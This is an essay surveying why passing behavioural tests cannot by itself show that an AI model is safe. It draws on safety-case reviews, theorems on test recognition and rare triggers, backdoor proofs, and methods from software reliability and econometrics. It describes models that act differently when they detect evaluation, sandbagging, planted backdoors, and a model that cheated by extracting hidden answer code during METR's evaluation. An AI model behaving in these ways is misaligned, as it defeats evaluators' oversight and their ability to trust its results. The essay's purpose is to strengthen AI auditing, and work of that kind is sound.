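In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. For an existing model, these assumptions largely match the premises that Balesni and colleagues list for claims of inability, including full elicitation. If the developer cannot justify them, nobody should infer anything about the model beyond its results on the specific tests. Barnett and Thiergart would also halt development if the justifications were inadequate.

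When the threat is human misuse, evaluators can have an advantage over misusers in eliciting a model's capabilities, because they can test a version with no safety training while the public gets only monitored access. They have no such advantage over a model that acts on its own, which is the threat in DeepMind's safety case. Barnett and Thiergart say it is unclear how anyone could justify a claim of full elicitation in that case.

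Barnett and Thiergart add further assumptions for models that do not exist yet. One is that early warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for evaluators to notice them. DeepMind needs a similar assumption to extend its conclusion to Gemini 2.5 Pro's successors, and so does the argument that models will pass awareness tests before they learn to fail them on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart do not think anyone can currently justify the assumption, because nobody can predict how long the gap will be or whether there will be one.

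Declaring an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true. DeepMind had declared that its model might sandbag, and the reviewers complained that the company then proceeded as if the model had not sandbagged. But the declaration helped the reviewers see which assumption to question. If the report had mentioned only the scores, readers might not have known there was anything to justify.

Two of the reviewers later took part in a more systematic check. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a robotics company that wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 and hopes to rely on DeepMind's safety case. They borrow the idea of a "felicitous falsehood" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. This is a simplification that is not literally true but is true enough for its purpose and helps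 people to understand something, as when a physicist ignores friction to explain how a pendulum swings. They then ask whether four assumptions in DeepMind's case are true enough for the company to rely on:

- Stealth in humans is a good guide to stealth in AI systems.
- Oversight works as well on AI systems as it does on people.
- Situational awareness consists of the three parts DeepMind names: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to pursue a goal, and seeking new information.
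- A model without stealth and situational awareness cannot cause unacceptable harm.

None of the four assumptions passed. The team replaced the one about oversight with specific controls and recorded the other three as defeaters because they lacked sufficient evidence. The result is not fully independent of the April review, whose lead author and safety-case specialist also worked on this paper. The team also judged the assumptions against the needs of an imaginary company with a much lower tolerance for harm than DeepMind's. But the company's position is realistic, because DeepMind's argument relies on oversight inside Google, which a customer who buys the model does not get.

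Barrett and colleagues doubt that arguments from inability will remain viable for the most capable models. They cite the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026. They propose instead to assume that the agent is misaligned and capable, and to argue that the company's controls would stop it anyway. They imagine an adversary that writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer and has read the whole review process. The company would measure how many deliberately harmful changes its checks catch, and fit the robots with physical limits that no software can override.

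This removes the circularity that the April reviewers found. One defeater on the team's list is that an aware model might recognise a test and change its behaviour. This is a serious threat to the argument from inability, but it does not apply to the argument from controls, which never assumes that the model lacks awareness. The argument from controls has its own assumptions, above all that the agent cannot interfere with the controls. For instance, if the agent helped to write the checking tools, they might miss the same problems it does, so the team would not count any tool the agent had worked on as an independent check. Most of the evidence that the controls work does not exist yet, so the team changed the imaginary company's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing and testing the controls.

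## When passing tests cannot separate a safe system from an unsafe one

Gemini 2.5 Pro's low scores fitted two explanations equally well, and repeating the same tests would not have shown which was right. A property is *identifiable* under an audit if enough data would distinguish systems that have it from systems that lack it. Two systems are *observationally equivalent* under an audit if every possible set of results is equally likely from both. If a safe system and an unsafe one are observationally equivalent, safety is not identifiable under that audit, and no amount of the same kind of testing will separate them.

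Suppose one office assistant never uses a password without permission, while another refrains only when the activity log is running. An auditor who always leaves the log on will get the same results from both, however many tests they run. A single test with the log apparently off might expose the difference. Whether an auditor can tell the two assistants apart therefore depends on the audit as well as on the assistants.

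### Systems that behave well only in tests

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about systems that can recognise a test. An evaluator runs a fixed set of tests and records the resulting histories, which are sequences of inputs and responses. The system chooses each response on the basis of the history so far and a signal z, which can be anything it observes that correlates with being tested, such as a standard safety preamble or an unusually tidy set of files. A hypothesis θ about the system specifies how likely it is to give each response, for every history and every signal. The theorem has three assumptions:

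- The evaluator sees the system's behaviour only on the finite set of histories that the tests can produce.
- The hypotheses under consideration include some in which behaviour depends on the signal.
- Two of the hypotheses, θ and θ′, agree about behaviour in every tested history but disagree about some untested ones.

It follows that no test of this kind can tell θ from θ′. The proof compares how likely the two hypotheses make any particular record h, in which each oᵢ is an input and each aᵢ a response:

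P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | test) ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | earlier history) π_θ(aᵢ | earlier history, oᵢ, z) dz.

The integral averages over the signals that occur in tests. The evaluator controls the inputs, so their probabilities do not depend on the hypothesis. The response probabilities, π_θ, are the same under θ and θ′ because the two hypotheses agree about every tested history. Each record, and any score the evaluator calculates from the records, is therefore equally likely under both. Using this evidence to decide between θ and θ′ is no better than guessing.

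I think the theorem's assumption that two systems agree in every test nearly contains its conclusion. If they behave identically in all the tests, the tests cannot separate them, and the proof never uses the assumption that behaviour can depend on a signal. Santos-Grueiro does not claim much more, describing the theorem as illustrative and denying that it is a universal impossibility result. The theorem's importance depends on whether real systems can form such pairs and whether an evaluator could separate them by adding tests.

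If two systems differ only in how they answer questions in Welsh, an evaluator can find the difference by adding questions in Welsh. But if an unsafe system behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, new tests with the same signs won't distinguish it from a safe system, so the evaluator has to remove the signs.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a ten-by-ten grid containing deadly lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, visible guardrails surround a bridge. In use, the guardrails appear only half the time, although the lava is just as dangerous. A robust agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A conditional agent also favors shorter paths, so it follows the safe path where guardrails are dense and takes a risky shortcut where they are not. Each agent ran 100,000 episodes in each setting.

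| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The conditional agent had one fewer failure than the robust agent in the tests, but in use it failed almost every time the guardrails were missing. An evaluator who had removed the guardrails from a few test layouts would have noticed this within minutes. The test is easy to fix once the evaluator knows which cue the agent depends on, but an evaluator of a language model may face thousands of possible cues.

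This can happen even when the agent has no conflicting aim. Santos-Grueiro describes another agent that relies on the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. This agent is fragile rather than strategic, but if every test includes guardrails, the evaluator still gets no warning from its results.

To show that a language model can also behave this way, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to give one label when its instructions said it was under evaluation and another when they described ordinary use. It chose the intended label every time on new questions, but usually gave neither label when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. It had learned to respond to particular phrases, which is a much more limited ability than inferring from hints that it is being tested.

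The experiment shows that training can produce a rule like "refuse only under evaluation" when the trainers reward it directly. It is partly a reply to people who expect training to favour simple behaviour and therefore avoid such rules. We can't infer from this result how often such a rule would arise when nobody was trying to teach it.

### How different can behaviour be in tests and in use?

A system can treat tests differently only to the extent that it can recognise them. Santos-Grueiro turns this into a bound that uses two standard quantities. The first is the mutual information I between the signals a system observes and the setting it is in, which measures how much the signals reduce uncertainty about the setting. If tests and use are equally likely, I is zero when the signals reveal nothing and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when they always reveal the setting. (A nat is a unit of information,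 like a bit but based on natural logarithms.) The other quantity is the total variation V between the system's behaviour in tests and in use, which is the largest difference in the probability of any kind of action. The bound is

V ≤ √(2I).

The setting can influence the system's actions only through the signals, so the actions cannot carry more information about the setting than the signals do. If the system acted very differently in the two settings, an observer could often tell from its actions which setting it was in, so the actions would carry a lot of information about the setting. Therefore, if I, the information the signals carry about the setting, is small, the system must behave similarly in both settings.

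A system has about 0.02 nats of information about its setting if its signals let it guess correctly 60% of the time whether it is being tested or in use. With that much information, V is at most 0.2, so a system that behaves safely in 99% of tests must behave safely at least 79% of the time in use.

A similar calculation gives a tighter limit for a system that never misbehaves in tests. An act that never occurs in tests but occurs with a small probability p in use carries about 0.35p nats of information about whether the system is being tested or used. If the signals available to the system carry 0.02 nats, p can be at most about 6%. The limit is tighter because the system has to wait for a sign that never appears in tests, and such signs must be rare if the signals carry little information overall. Still, 6% would be a terrible rate for a serious violation. To guarantee a rate below one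 in 10,000, the signals could carry no more than about 0.00003 nats.

The bound suggests reducing I, which evaluators can do without knowing anything about the system's aims. They can build tests from real users' requests, remove the standard preambles and give the system ordinary, untidy files. They can also add features of tests to ordinary use. Either change makes the two settings harder to tell apart, which limits honest and deceptive systems equally.

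It is harder to know how much information remains. An evaluator could train a classifier to distinguish records of tests from records of use and estimate I from its accuracy. But this estimate only covers the information the classifier uses, and the system under test may use clues that the classifier misses. The evaluator would have to assume that the system is not much better than the classifier at distinguishing tests from use, which is most likely to be false for systems with good situational awareness.

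Long tasks make the problem worse because the quantity I covers everything the system has observed before it acts. Twenty-five independent clues of 0.02 nats each could together provide almost 0.5 nats. At 0.5 nats, the bound on V reaches 1, which allows completely different behaviour in the two settings.

### Violations too rare to appear in tests

An unsafe system that doesn't distinguish tests from real use can still pass if the conditions that lead to a violation are rare in the tests. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that testers have rarely driven in snow. A customer in a snowy region will drive in snow often.

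In Srivastava's model, a trigger is any input on which the unsafe system behaves differently from a safe one. Triggers make up a fraction ε of the inputs in tests and a fraction δ of the inputs in use, and L is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs. A passive auditor draws m independent inputs from the test distribution, observes the outputs and estimates the harm the system will do in use. For at least one of the two systems, the auditor's average error must be at least

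(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The last factor is the probability that none of the m inputs is a trigger. When that happens, the safe and unsafe systems give the same answers, so any estimate that is accurate for one will be wrong for the other. Suppose one in 10,000 test inputs is a trigger, but half of the inputs in use are, and the unsafe system causes harm on every trigger and on no other input. After 1,000 tests, the estimate's average error is at least 11 percentage points for one of the systems, whatever statistical method the auditor uses.

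After 100,000 tests this lower limit is almost zero, because the auditor will nearly always have hit a trigger. If ε were zero, the limit would stay at δL/4 for any number of tests. This is the case for Santos-Grueiro's conditional systems, because no test triggers them.

Red teams do not sample at random. They choose each question in the light of earlier answers, and one might hope that this helps them find triggers faster. Srivastava constructs a family of systems for which it doesn't. The triggers are scattered so irregularly that every new input has the same chance ε of being one, whatever the auditor has learned so far. For at least one system in the family, an auditor who makes m queries must have an average error of at least

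(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same values of ε and L and the same 1,000 queries, this limit is only about 0.002 percentage points. It is so small because triggers in this family are as rare in use as in tests, which leaves little harm for the auditor to miss. The result therefore doesn't show that a skilled red team would overlook a system that is dangerous half the time. Triggers that are common in use, like snow, tend to share a feature that people can think of and test. To prove that a clever auditor could miss a large risk, Srivastava also assumes that someone in the deployment environment holds a secret for generating triggers, which auditors cannot feasibly generate without it.

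When an auditor samples at random, it is easy to calculate how many tests are enough to find a trigger. The probability of missing every trigger in m tests is (1 − ε)ᵐ, and to bring this down to η the auditor needs about

m = ln(1/η)/ε.

For a 95% chance of detection, η is 0.05 and the numerator is about 3. The auditor then needs about 3,000 queries if one input in 1,000 is a trigger, and about 30,000 if one in 10,000 is. The audits in the *Beam Model Technical Report* consisted of 320 runs per model, which would give only about a 3% chance of revealing a violation that occurs once in 10,000 runs. Auditors stage scenarios partly to make violations more frequent than in ordinary use, but they have to assume that the staging has raised the rate enough.

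The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises a violation when it appears. If a judge model detects only half of the violations, the auditor needs twice as many queries.

Developers increasingly use AI to search for failures, and a better search will find more of them within a given budget. But Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain why finding no failures doesn't prove a program safe. An exploit is an input that makes a program do something it must never do. Finding one proves the program unsafe, but no finite number of passed tests proves it safe. They use Turing's theorem that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will halt to show that any search with a fixed budget for each program will miss the exploits in infinitely many unsafe programs, however well it chooses which inputs to try.

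This result concerns all possible programs, so someone may still be able to prove that a particular one is safe. A chatbot that limits conversation length has finitely many inputs, and a tester could in principle try them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts of just 100 tokens. Kang and Kim also use a stricter standard than most safety cases, which aim only to show that a violation is unlikely.

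### What engineers learned from testing software

Engineers had the same problem long before language models, when they tried to show that the software in aircraft and power stations would almost never fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

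Repairing faults as they appear takes too long. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the removal of its first bug and its sixth. If improvement continued at that rate, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

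Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how far someone should trust a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer who begins with no relevant knowledge, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a 50:50 chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure. The formula behind this estimate also works approximately if we count conversations instead of hours. After 30,000 test conversations without a violation, the chance that the next million will also have none is only about 3%. This assumes that the tests are statistically representative of ordinary use, a condition that Littlewood and Strigini stress.

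An observer who starts with a stronger belief can reach a more confident conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini show that after testing a program for a thousand hours, an auditor can claim it will probably run for a million only if they essentially believed this before the test. Such an auditor has assumed the property, and the test has contributed almost nothing.

Other evidence, such as the developer's record, might justify the belief. If a development method has succeeded on all n earlier products, and we know nothing else about it, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last eight models all proved safe, this gives 90%. Littlewood and Strigini think even such modest figures are probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in some important way. This is a particular concern in AI, where developers build each new model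 to do things that earlier models could not.

Later work has qualified these conclusions but not overturned them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems recommends this kind of testing but acknowledges that using it to demonstrate extremely high reliability is very difficult.

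AI evaluators have some advantages over the engineers of 1993. They often want to rule out failure rates well above one in a billion, and they can run many copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a day could be shown to meet their target in 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Evaluators can easily run 30,000 short conversations with a chatbot. If each test is a task that takes an agent a day, 30,000 tests would take 82 years one after another, or a month with 1,000 copies running at once. Somebody must then judge the results, and Butler and Finelli point out that this may take much longer than producing them.

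### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

Someone who controls a system's training may be able to make a violation much harder to find than one that arose by chance. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or reject loans. The company secretly gives the classifier a backdoor. Anyone with the backdoor's key can get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. The bank tests the classifier on ordinary applications and finds it accurate.

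Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier. Even an auditor with black-box access to both the original and the altered version could not feasibly find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of the internet's security already relies on.

Their result for white-box access is more surprising but much narrower. It applies to two ways of training simple models, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer and random weights. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor given the complete model and the training data still cannot efficiently tell the model from an honestly trained one. The proof for random Fourier features assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are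 regular arrangements of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The proof for the networks assumes that some faint patterns in noisy data are hard to detect.

These results all concern auditors with realistic amounts of computing power. An auditor with unlimited time could try every input and find the backdoor, so the honest and altered classifiers are not, strictly speaking, observationally equivalent. A useful audit therefore requires both identifiability and enough computing power to find the evidence.

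Auditors may still find some backdoors in language models. The white-box proofs cover much simpler models, and a dishonest trainer may use a cruder method than the one in the proofs. The proofs also give no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a trigger this well hidden. Santos-Grueiro's Llama model, for example, responded to an explicit statement that it was under evaluation, a trigger an auditor could easily guess. But if their assumptions about hard problems are correct, the proofs rule out a general method for detecting every backdoor.

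Suppose developers invented a training method that made classifiers perfectly robust, so that no small change to an input could produce a wrong answer. If a dishonest trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in these classifiers, nobody could efficiently distinguish a perfectly robust classifier from one that would fail on a slightly altered version of every input. An auditor therefore could not certify robustness just by examining the finished classifier.

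Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor, and they look for defences that do not depend on finding it. The customer could supply the random numbers and require proof that the trainer ran the training correctly. This would work if the trainer provided only computing power, but it is much harder to arrange if the trainer also provides the expertise. The customer could also train the classifier a little further in the hope of damaging the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the customer knows the size of the secret input changes that trigger it, but a trainer who knows about the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

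### Testing against a named list of alternatives

In all these results, the auditor knows little about what the unsafe system might be like. An auditor who can list the possibilities in advance is in a much better position. *Beyond Local Accuracy* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a finite list of policies with fixed answers, a set of tests identifies a property exactly when no policy with the property gives the same answers on every test as one without it.

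If a policy with the property and a policy without it gave all the same answers, any method would reach the same verdict on both and be wrong about one. If no such pair exists, the auditor can determine whether a system has the property by comparing its answers with the list. The auditor can check whether such a pair exists before running a model.

Luo and colleagues apply the idea to tests of reasoning in which each answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". The ideal policy answers the original question correctly, changes its answer when an edit changes the relevant facts, and otherwise keeps it. The list also contains six flawed policies. One keeps its original answer after every edit, another changes it after every edit, and the other four fail in different ways, such as always choosing the same label. Three versions of the question, six ways of assigning labels to the answers, and two ways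 of obtaining the model's choice give 36 possible test cells.

All seven policies answer any single original question correctly, so it cannot tell them apart. All 36 cells together distinguish every policy from every other, but two well-chosen cells are enough to distinguish the ideal policy from the six flawed ones, and 26 pairs work. Each of these pairs contains one edit that should change the answer and one that should not, and obtains the model's choice in a different way for each. An auditor who uses only two cells can tell that a flawed system is not the ideal policy, but may not be able to tell which flaw it has.

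The difference between the tests also matters for real models. Luo and colleagues tested two small language models, which answered 62% of the original questions correctly. The models answered the original question correctly and responded properly to both edits only 32% of the time. Someone who saw only the first figure could not have known the second.

These were tests of reasoning, and the number two depends on which policies are in the list. But auditors can use the same procedure for a safety property by listing the possible explanations for a pass and checking whether any planned test would give different results under each. DeepMind's evaluators, for instance, could have seen before running any trials that they needed a different kind of test alongside their awareness tests, such as training a copy of the model.

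The auditor must now assume that the list is complete, much as Balesni and colleagues require a complete list of capabilities. This can be a better assumption than the system's honesty, because others can inspect the list and suggest additions. But an eighth policy that gave the ideal answers in the two chosen cells and bad answers elsewhere would pass. The smallest set of tests offers the least protection against such a policy, so an auditor who doubts the list should keep some of the tests that the list makes redundant.

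## Which assumptions data can refute, as econometrics has found

An auditor with a list of possible explanations for a pass can choose tests that separate them, but has to assume that the list is complete. Economists have a similar problem because they often want to know what caused something when nobody ran an experiment, and all their methods depend on assumptions about how the data arose. The data can refute some of these assumptions but not others, and researchers in econometrics, the branch of statistics that economists use, have learned a good deal about which ones can be refuted.

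### When two estimates agree

Suppose an economist wants to know how much a training course raises people's earnings. Comparing people who took the course with people who didn't could mislead, because ambitious people may be more likely to enrol and would have earned more anyway. An instrumental variable, or instrument, is something that changes how many people take the course but has no other connection with their earnings. Living near the training centre might qualify. If people who live nearby are 50 percentage points more likely to enrol than people who live further away, and earn $500 a year more on average, the economist attributes the $500 to the extra enrolments. The estimated effect of the course is $500/0.5, or $1,000 a year.

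But suppose that jobs near the centre also pay $100 a year more. People who live nearby now earn $600 more, and the estimate rises to $1,200 although the course is still worth $1,000. In general, let β be the true effect, πᵢ the strength of instrument i (how much it changes enrolment) and γᵢ its violation (its connection with earnings by any other route). The instrument then estimates

(βπᵢ + γᵢ)/πᵢ = β + γᵢ/πᵢ.

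An economist with one instrument has one estimate and cannot tell how much of it is the effect and how much is bias. A second instrument gives a second estimate, and the Sargan–Hansen test, or overidentification test, checks whether the two agree. For two instruments, the test statistic is roughly the squared difference between the estimates divided by the variance of that difference. A large value means chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

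The table gives three cases in thousands of dollars. The true effect is 1 in all of them.

| Strengths | Violations | Estimates | Result with plenty of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁ = π₂ = 0.5 | γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.1 | 1.2 and 1.2 | Pass |
| π₁ = π₂ = 0.5 | γ₁ = 0.1, γ₂ = 0 | 1.2 and 1.0 | Fail |
| π₁ = 0.5, π₂ = 0.2 | γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.1 | 1.2 and 1.5 | Fail |

In the first case both instruments are bad, but they agree, so the test passes. In the second, the economist learns that at least one instrument is bad but not which. In the third, neither estimate is right. The test can refute the claim that γ₁/π₁ equals γ₂/π₂, but the economist needs both ratios to be zero. Adding instruments doesn't necessarily help, because most of them can agree on a wrong estimate, as when three give 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0.

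With limited data, the test may also miss a real disagreement. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.1 and their errors are independent, the test will detect the difference between 1.2 and 1.0 only about 29% of the time. The test can also wrongly reject the instruments when both are valid. If the course helps some people more than others, and the two instruments bring different people to it, the estimates will differ.

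An auditor can compare two measurements of a model's ability in the same way. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but holds back under two different prompts, scoring 20% with both. From the matching scores, the auditor can conclude only that both have the same bias, which might be zero. If a copy of the model then scores 60% after the auditor trains it on a few correct solutions, at least one method must be wrong. The auditor has an advantage over the economist because deliberate underperformance can only lower a score. The auditor can therefore believe the higher score if the successes are genuine and the training did not teach the skill.

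### Why no general diagnostic exists

Statisticians use many other checks, or diagnostics, on the assumptions behind their models. Freedman (2009), in *Diagnostics cannot have much power against general alternatives*, argues that these checks have little power unless the researcher can define the alternatives narrowly. Without further assumptions, data generally cannot show that a distribution is smooth. Even if we assume smoothness, data generally cannot show that the observations are independent, meaning that no observation carries information about the others. Even if we then assume independence, data generally cannot show that all the observations come from the same distribution.

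A test for independence can fail to detect even extreme dependence. Suppose a test accepts 95% of the data sets that come from independent observations. A process could flip a coin once to choose between two very different data sets that the test accepts, and then produce the chosen one. Anyone who sees the first observation can predict all the rest, so the observations could hardly be more dependent, but the test accepts them every time.

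In *Limits of Econometrics*, Freedman says that researchers should probably use diagnostics more often, but that diagnostics work only when the breakdown in the assumptions is fairly localised, "a technical problem which has a technical fix". To find the right model among all possible ones, a researcher needs a strong theory that rules most of them out, and Freedman thinks social scientists rarely have one. He quotes the economist James Heckman's remark that "many models may explain the same data".

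Diagnostics are good at finding the localised breakdowns common in AI evaluations, such as a broken tool or a wrong answer key. But I think Freedman's argument is more worrying for audits of AI than for economics. A process that doesn't respond to a test will produce data that hide a violation only by accident, but a model that recognises the test and tries to pass it has a reason to produce exactly those data. An auditor therefore can't dismiss the strange alternatives as easily.

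Freedman also asks researchers to state which assumptions they checked, how they checked them, and which they did not check. Barnett and Thiergart's proposal would require something similar of AI developers.

### What happens after a passed check

Economists routinely check one assumption behind a method called difference-in-differences. In 2014 some American states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, and others did not. To estimate the effect on insurance coverage, a researcher calculates how much coverage rose in the states that expanded and subtracts the rise in the other states. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that coverage would have risen equally in both groups without the expansion. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers usually check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years.

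Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, examined how well this check works. He found 70 papers in three leading economics journals from 2014 to 2018 that included the kind of graph researchers use for it. Most did not provide the data he needed, and after applying his other criteria he had 12 left. For each paper, he supposed that the two groups had been drifting apart at a steady rate, and calculated the rates that the check would detect 50% and 80% of the time. He used the paper's own estimates of statistical noise to calculate how much such a drift would distort the results.

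Even a drift that the check would detect 80% of the time often produced a bias about as large as the effect the paper reported. With that drift, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true effect less than half the time in 10 of the 12 papers. With a drift that the check would detect half the time, the interval in the worst-affected paper contained the true effect only 24% of the time, and only 13% of the time if the researchers looked only at data that had passed the check.

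A simple example from Roth explains the low power. Suppose a study has one period before the policy and one after it, with equal noise in both estimates, and the policy has no effect. A steady drift moves the two estimates equally far from zero in opposite directions. If the check detects the drift half the time, the study will also find a false effect half the time, ten times as often as it should. A longer period after the policy makes a false effect more likely because the drift has more time to accumulate. More periods before the policy would help detect a steady drift, but not one that began just before the policy.

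Passing the check can also make the bias worse. Researchers measure both estimates relative to the year just before the policy. Suppose the treated group was drifting upwards, but by chance had a bad final year before the policy. The bad year hides some of the earlier drift, which makes the study more likely to pass, and also exaggerates the rise afterwards. With one period on each side, the average estimate among studies that pass is

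τ + δ + (C/V)(E[b | pass] − E[b]),

where τ is the true effect, δ is the bias from the drift, b is the estimate from before the policy, V is its variance, and C is its covariance with the estimate from after the policy. The last term is the extra bias from selecting studies that pass. If the two estimates have equal noise and a correlation of 0.5, a drift that the check detects half the time produces a bias of 1.96 standard errors. Among studies that pass, the average bias is about 2.36 standard errors, or 20% more.

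In the 12 papers Roth studied, with a drift that the check would detect half the time, selection increased the bias by up to 103% for the first period after the policy and by up to 48% for the average over all periods. It reduced the bias for the average in two papers. Roth proves that selection makes the bias worse if the drift always goes in the same direction and all estimates have equal variances and equal positive correlations. He warns that the check may have had unusually low power in the published papers he studied, and that his figures are for steady drifts.

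Researchers should still take a failed check seriously. Suppose half of all studies have the drift in the last example and the rest have none. If journals published only studies that passed the check, the average bias in published studies would fall by about 17%, because the check removes a larger share of the biased studies than of the unbiased ones. But if nine in ten studies had the drift, the average bias would rise by about 10%.

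One result supports researchers who continue after a pass. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille showed that when trends really are parallel, the usual confidence intervals remain valid after a pass, though somewhat conservative. This reassures only researchers who already believe that trends are parallel, which is what they were trying to check.

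Auditors can apply Roth's advice about statistical power. Suppose an evaluator wants to check that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and examines 300 runs of each. If the agent misbehaves in 1% of tests and 3% of ordinary runs, a standard comparison will detect the difference only about 40% of the time. Otherwise, the evaluator will find no significant difference, even though the agent misbehaves three times as often in ordinary use. The evaluator should therefore report how large a difference the check could reliably have detected.

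Auditors should also avoid using the same runs to decide whether a model passes and to estimate how safe it is. An agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without a violation, in which case its estimated violation rate is zero. Unlike an economist studying past events, an auditor can usually run the agent again after it passes and estimate the rate from the new runs alone. The same caution applies to discarding suspicious scenarios. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* warns that researchers who drop groups with suspicious trends after seeing the data bring back the bias that Roth described.

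### Looking for the violation somewhere else

Sometimes researchers can measure a violation where it can't be confused with the treatment's effect. Suppose vaccinated people die less often in the flu season, and a researcher suspects that they were healthier to begin with. The researcher could compare death rates in summer, when there is very little flu to prevent. If vaccinated people also die less often then, something other than protection against flu must explain at least that difference. Summer deaths are a negative control, an outcome that the treatment should not affect but the suspected source of bias would.

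Roth recommends considering a related method by Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro, which uses a second variable that is affected by the source of bias but not by the policy. The researcher uses changes in this variable to correct the estimate, not just to check for bias. For instance, if the source of bias moves the second variable twice as much as the outcome, and the second variable changes by 4, the researcher subtracts 2 from the estimated effect. The correction depends on knowing this ratio and on the policy having no effect on the second variable.

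An auditor testing a model for dangerous chemistry knowledge could include harmless questions that the model reliably answers in ordinary use, and make them look like the rest of the test. Suppose the model normally gets 95% of these right but gets only 70% right in the test. Lack of knowledge can't explain the drop, so the auditor has reason to doubt the model's low score on the dangerous questions too. The cause might be deliberate underperformance, or safety training that makes the model refuse anything resembling a dangerous request. In either case, the score would understate what the model knows.

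The auditor learns less if the model does equally well on the harmless control questions in both settings, because a model that could distinguish them from the dangerous questions might fail only the dangerous ones. The auditor therefore has to assume that whatever lowers the score on the dangerous questions would also lower it on the controls. This assumption is easier to believe if people who don't know which questions are controls can't pick them out.

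Auditors can also use negative controls to check a judge model. An auditor could give the judge records of staged tests in which the agent had no opportunity to misbehave. If the judge flags misbehaviour in 5% of these, false positives alone could explain a 5% rate in the real tests.

### Reporting a range

An auditor who can neither confirm an assumption nor measure its violation can still work out which conclusions would hold without it. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as partial identification. The researcher reports every answer consistent with the data and with the assumptions they are willing to defend, rather than assuming whatever is necessary to get a single answer.

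Suppose an auditor stages 320 tests and excludes 40 because the agent seemed to recognise them. In the other 280, the agent misbehaves three times, a rate of 1.1%. To apply this rate to all 320, the auditor must assume that the agent would have misbehaved at about the same rate in the 40 excluded tests if it had not recognised them. Without that assumption, the agent might have misbehaved in none of the 40 or in all of them, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.9% (3/320) to 13.4% (43/320).

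This range does not account for sampling error, but it would not get narrower if the auditor ran ten times as many tests and excluded the same share. To narrow it, the auditor must either find out more about the excluded tests or defend another assumption. For example, assuming that the agent would have misbehaved at least as often in the excluded tests as in the others raises the lower end from 0.9% to 1.1%. The upper end stays at 13.4%, and a developer who wants to claim a much lower rate has to justify it.

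METR (2026) faced a similar choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

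| Treatment of cheating attempts | Assumption about those attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | The model could not have succeeded honestly | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | The model would have done about as well as on similar tasks | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Cheating shows the same ability as an honest solution | Over 270 hours | Not given |

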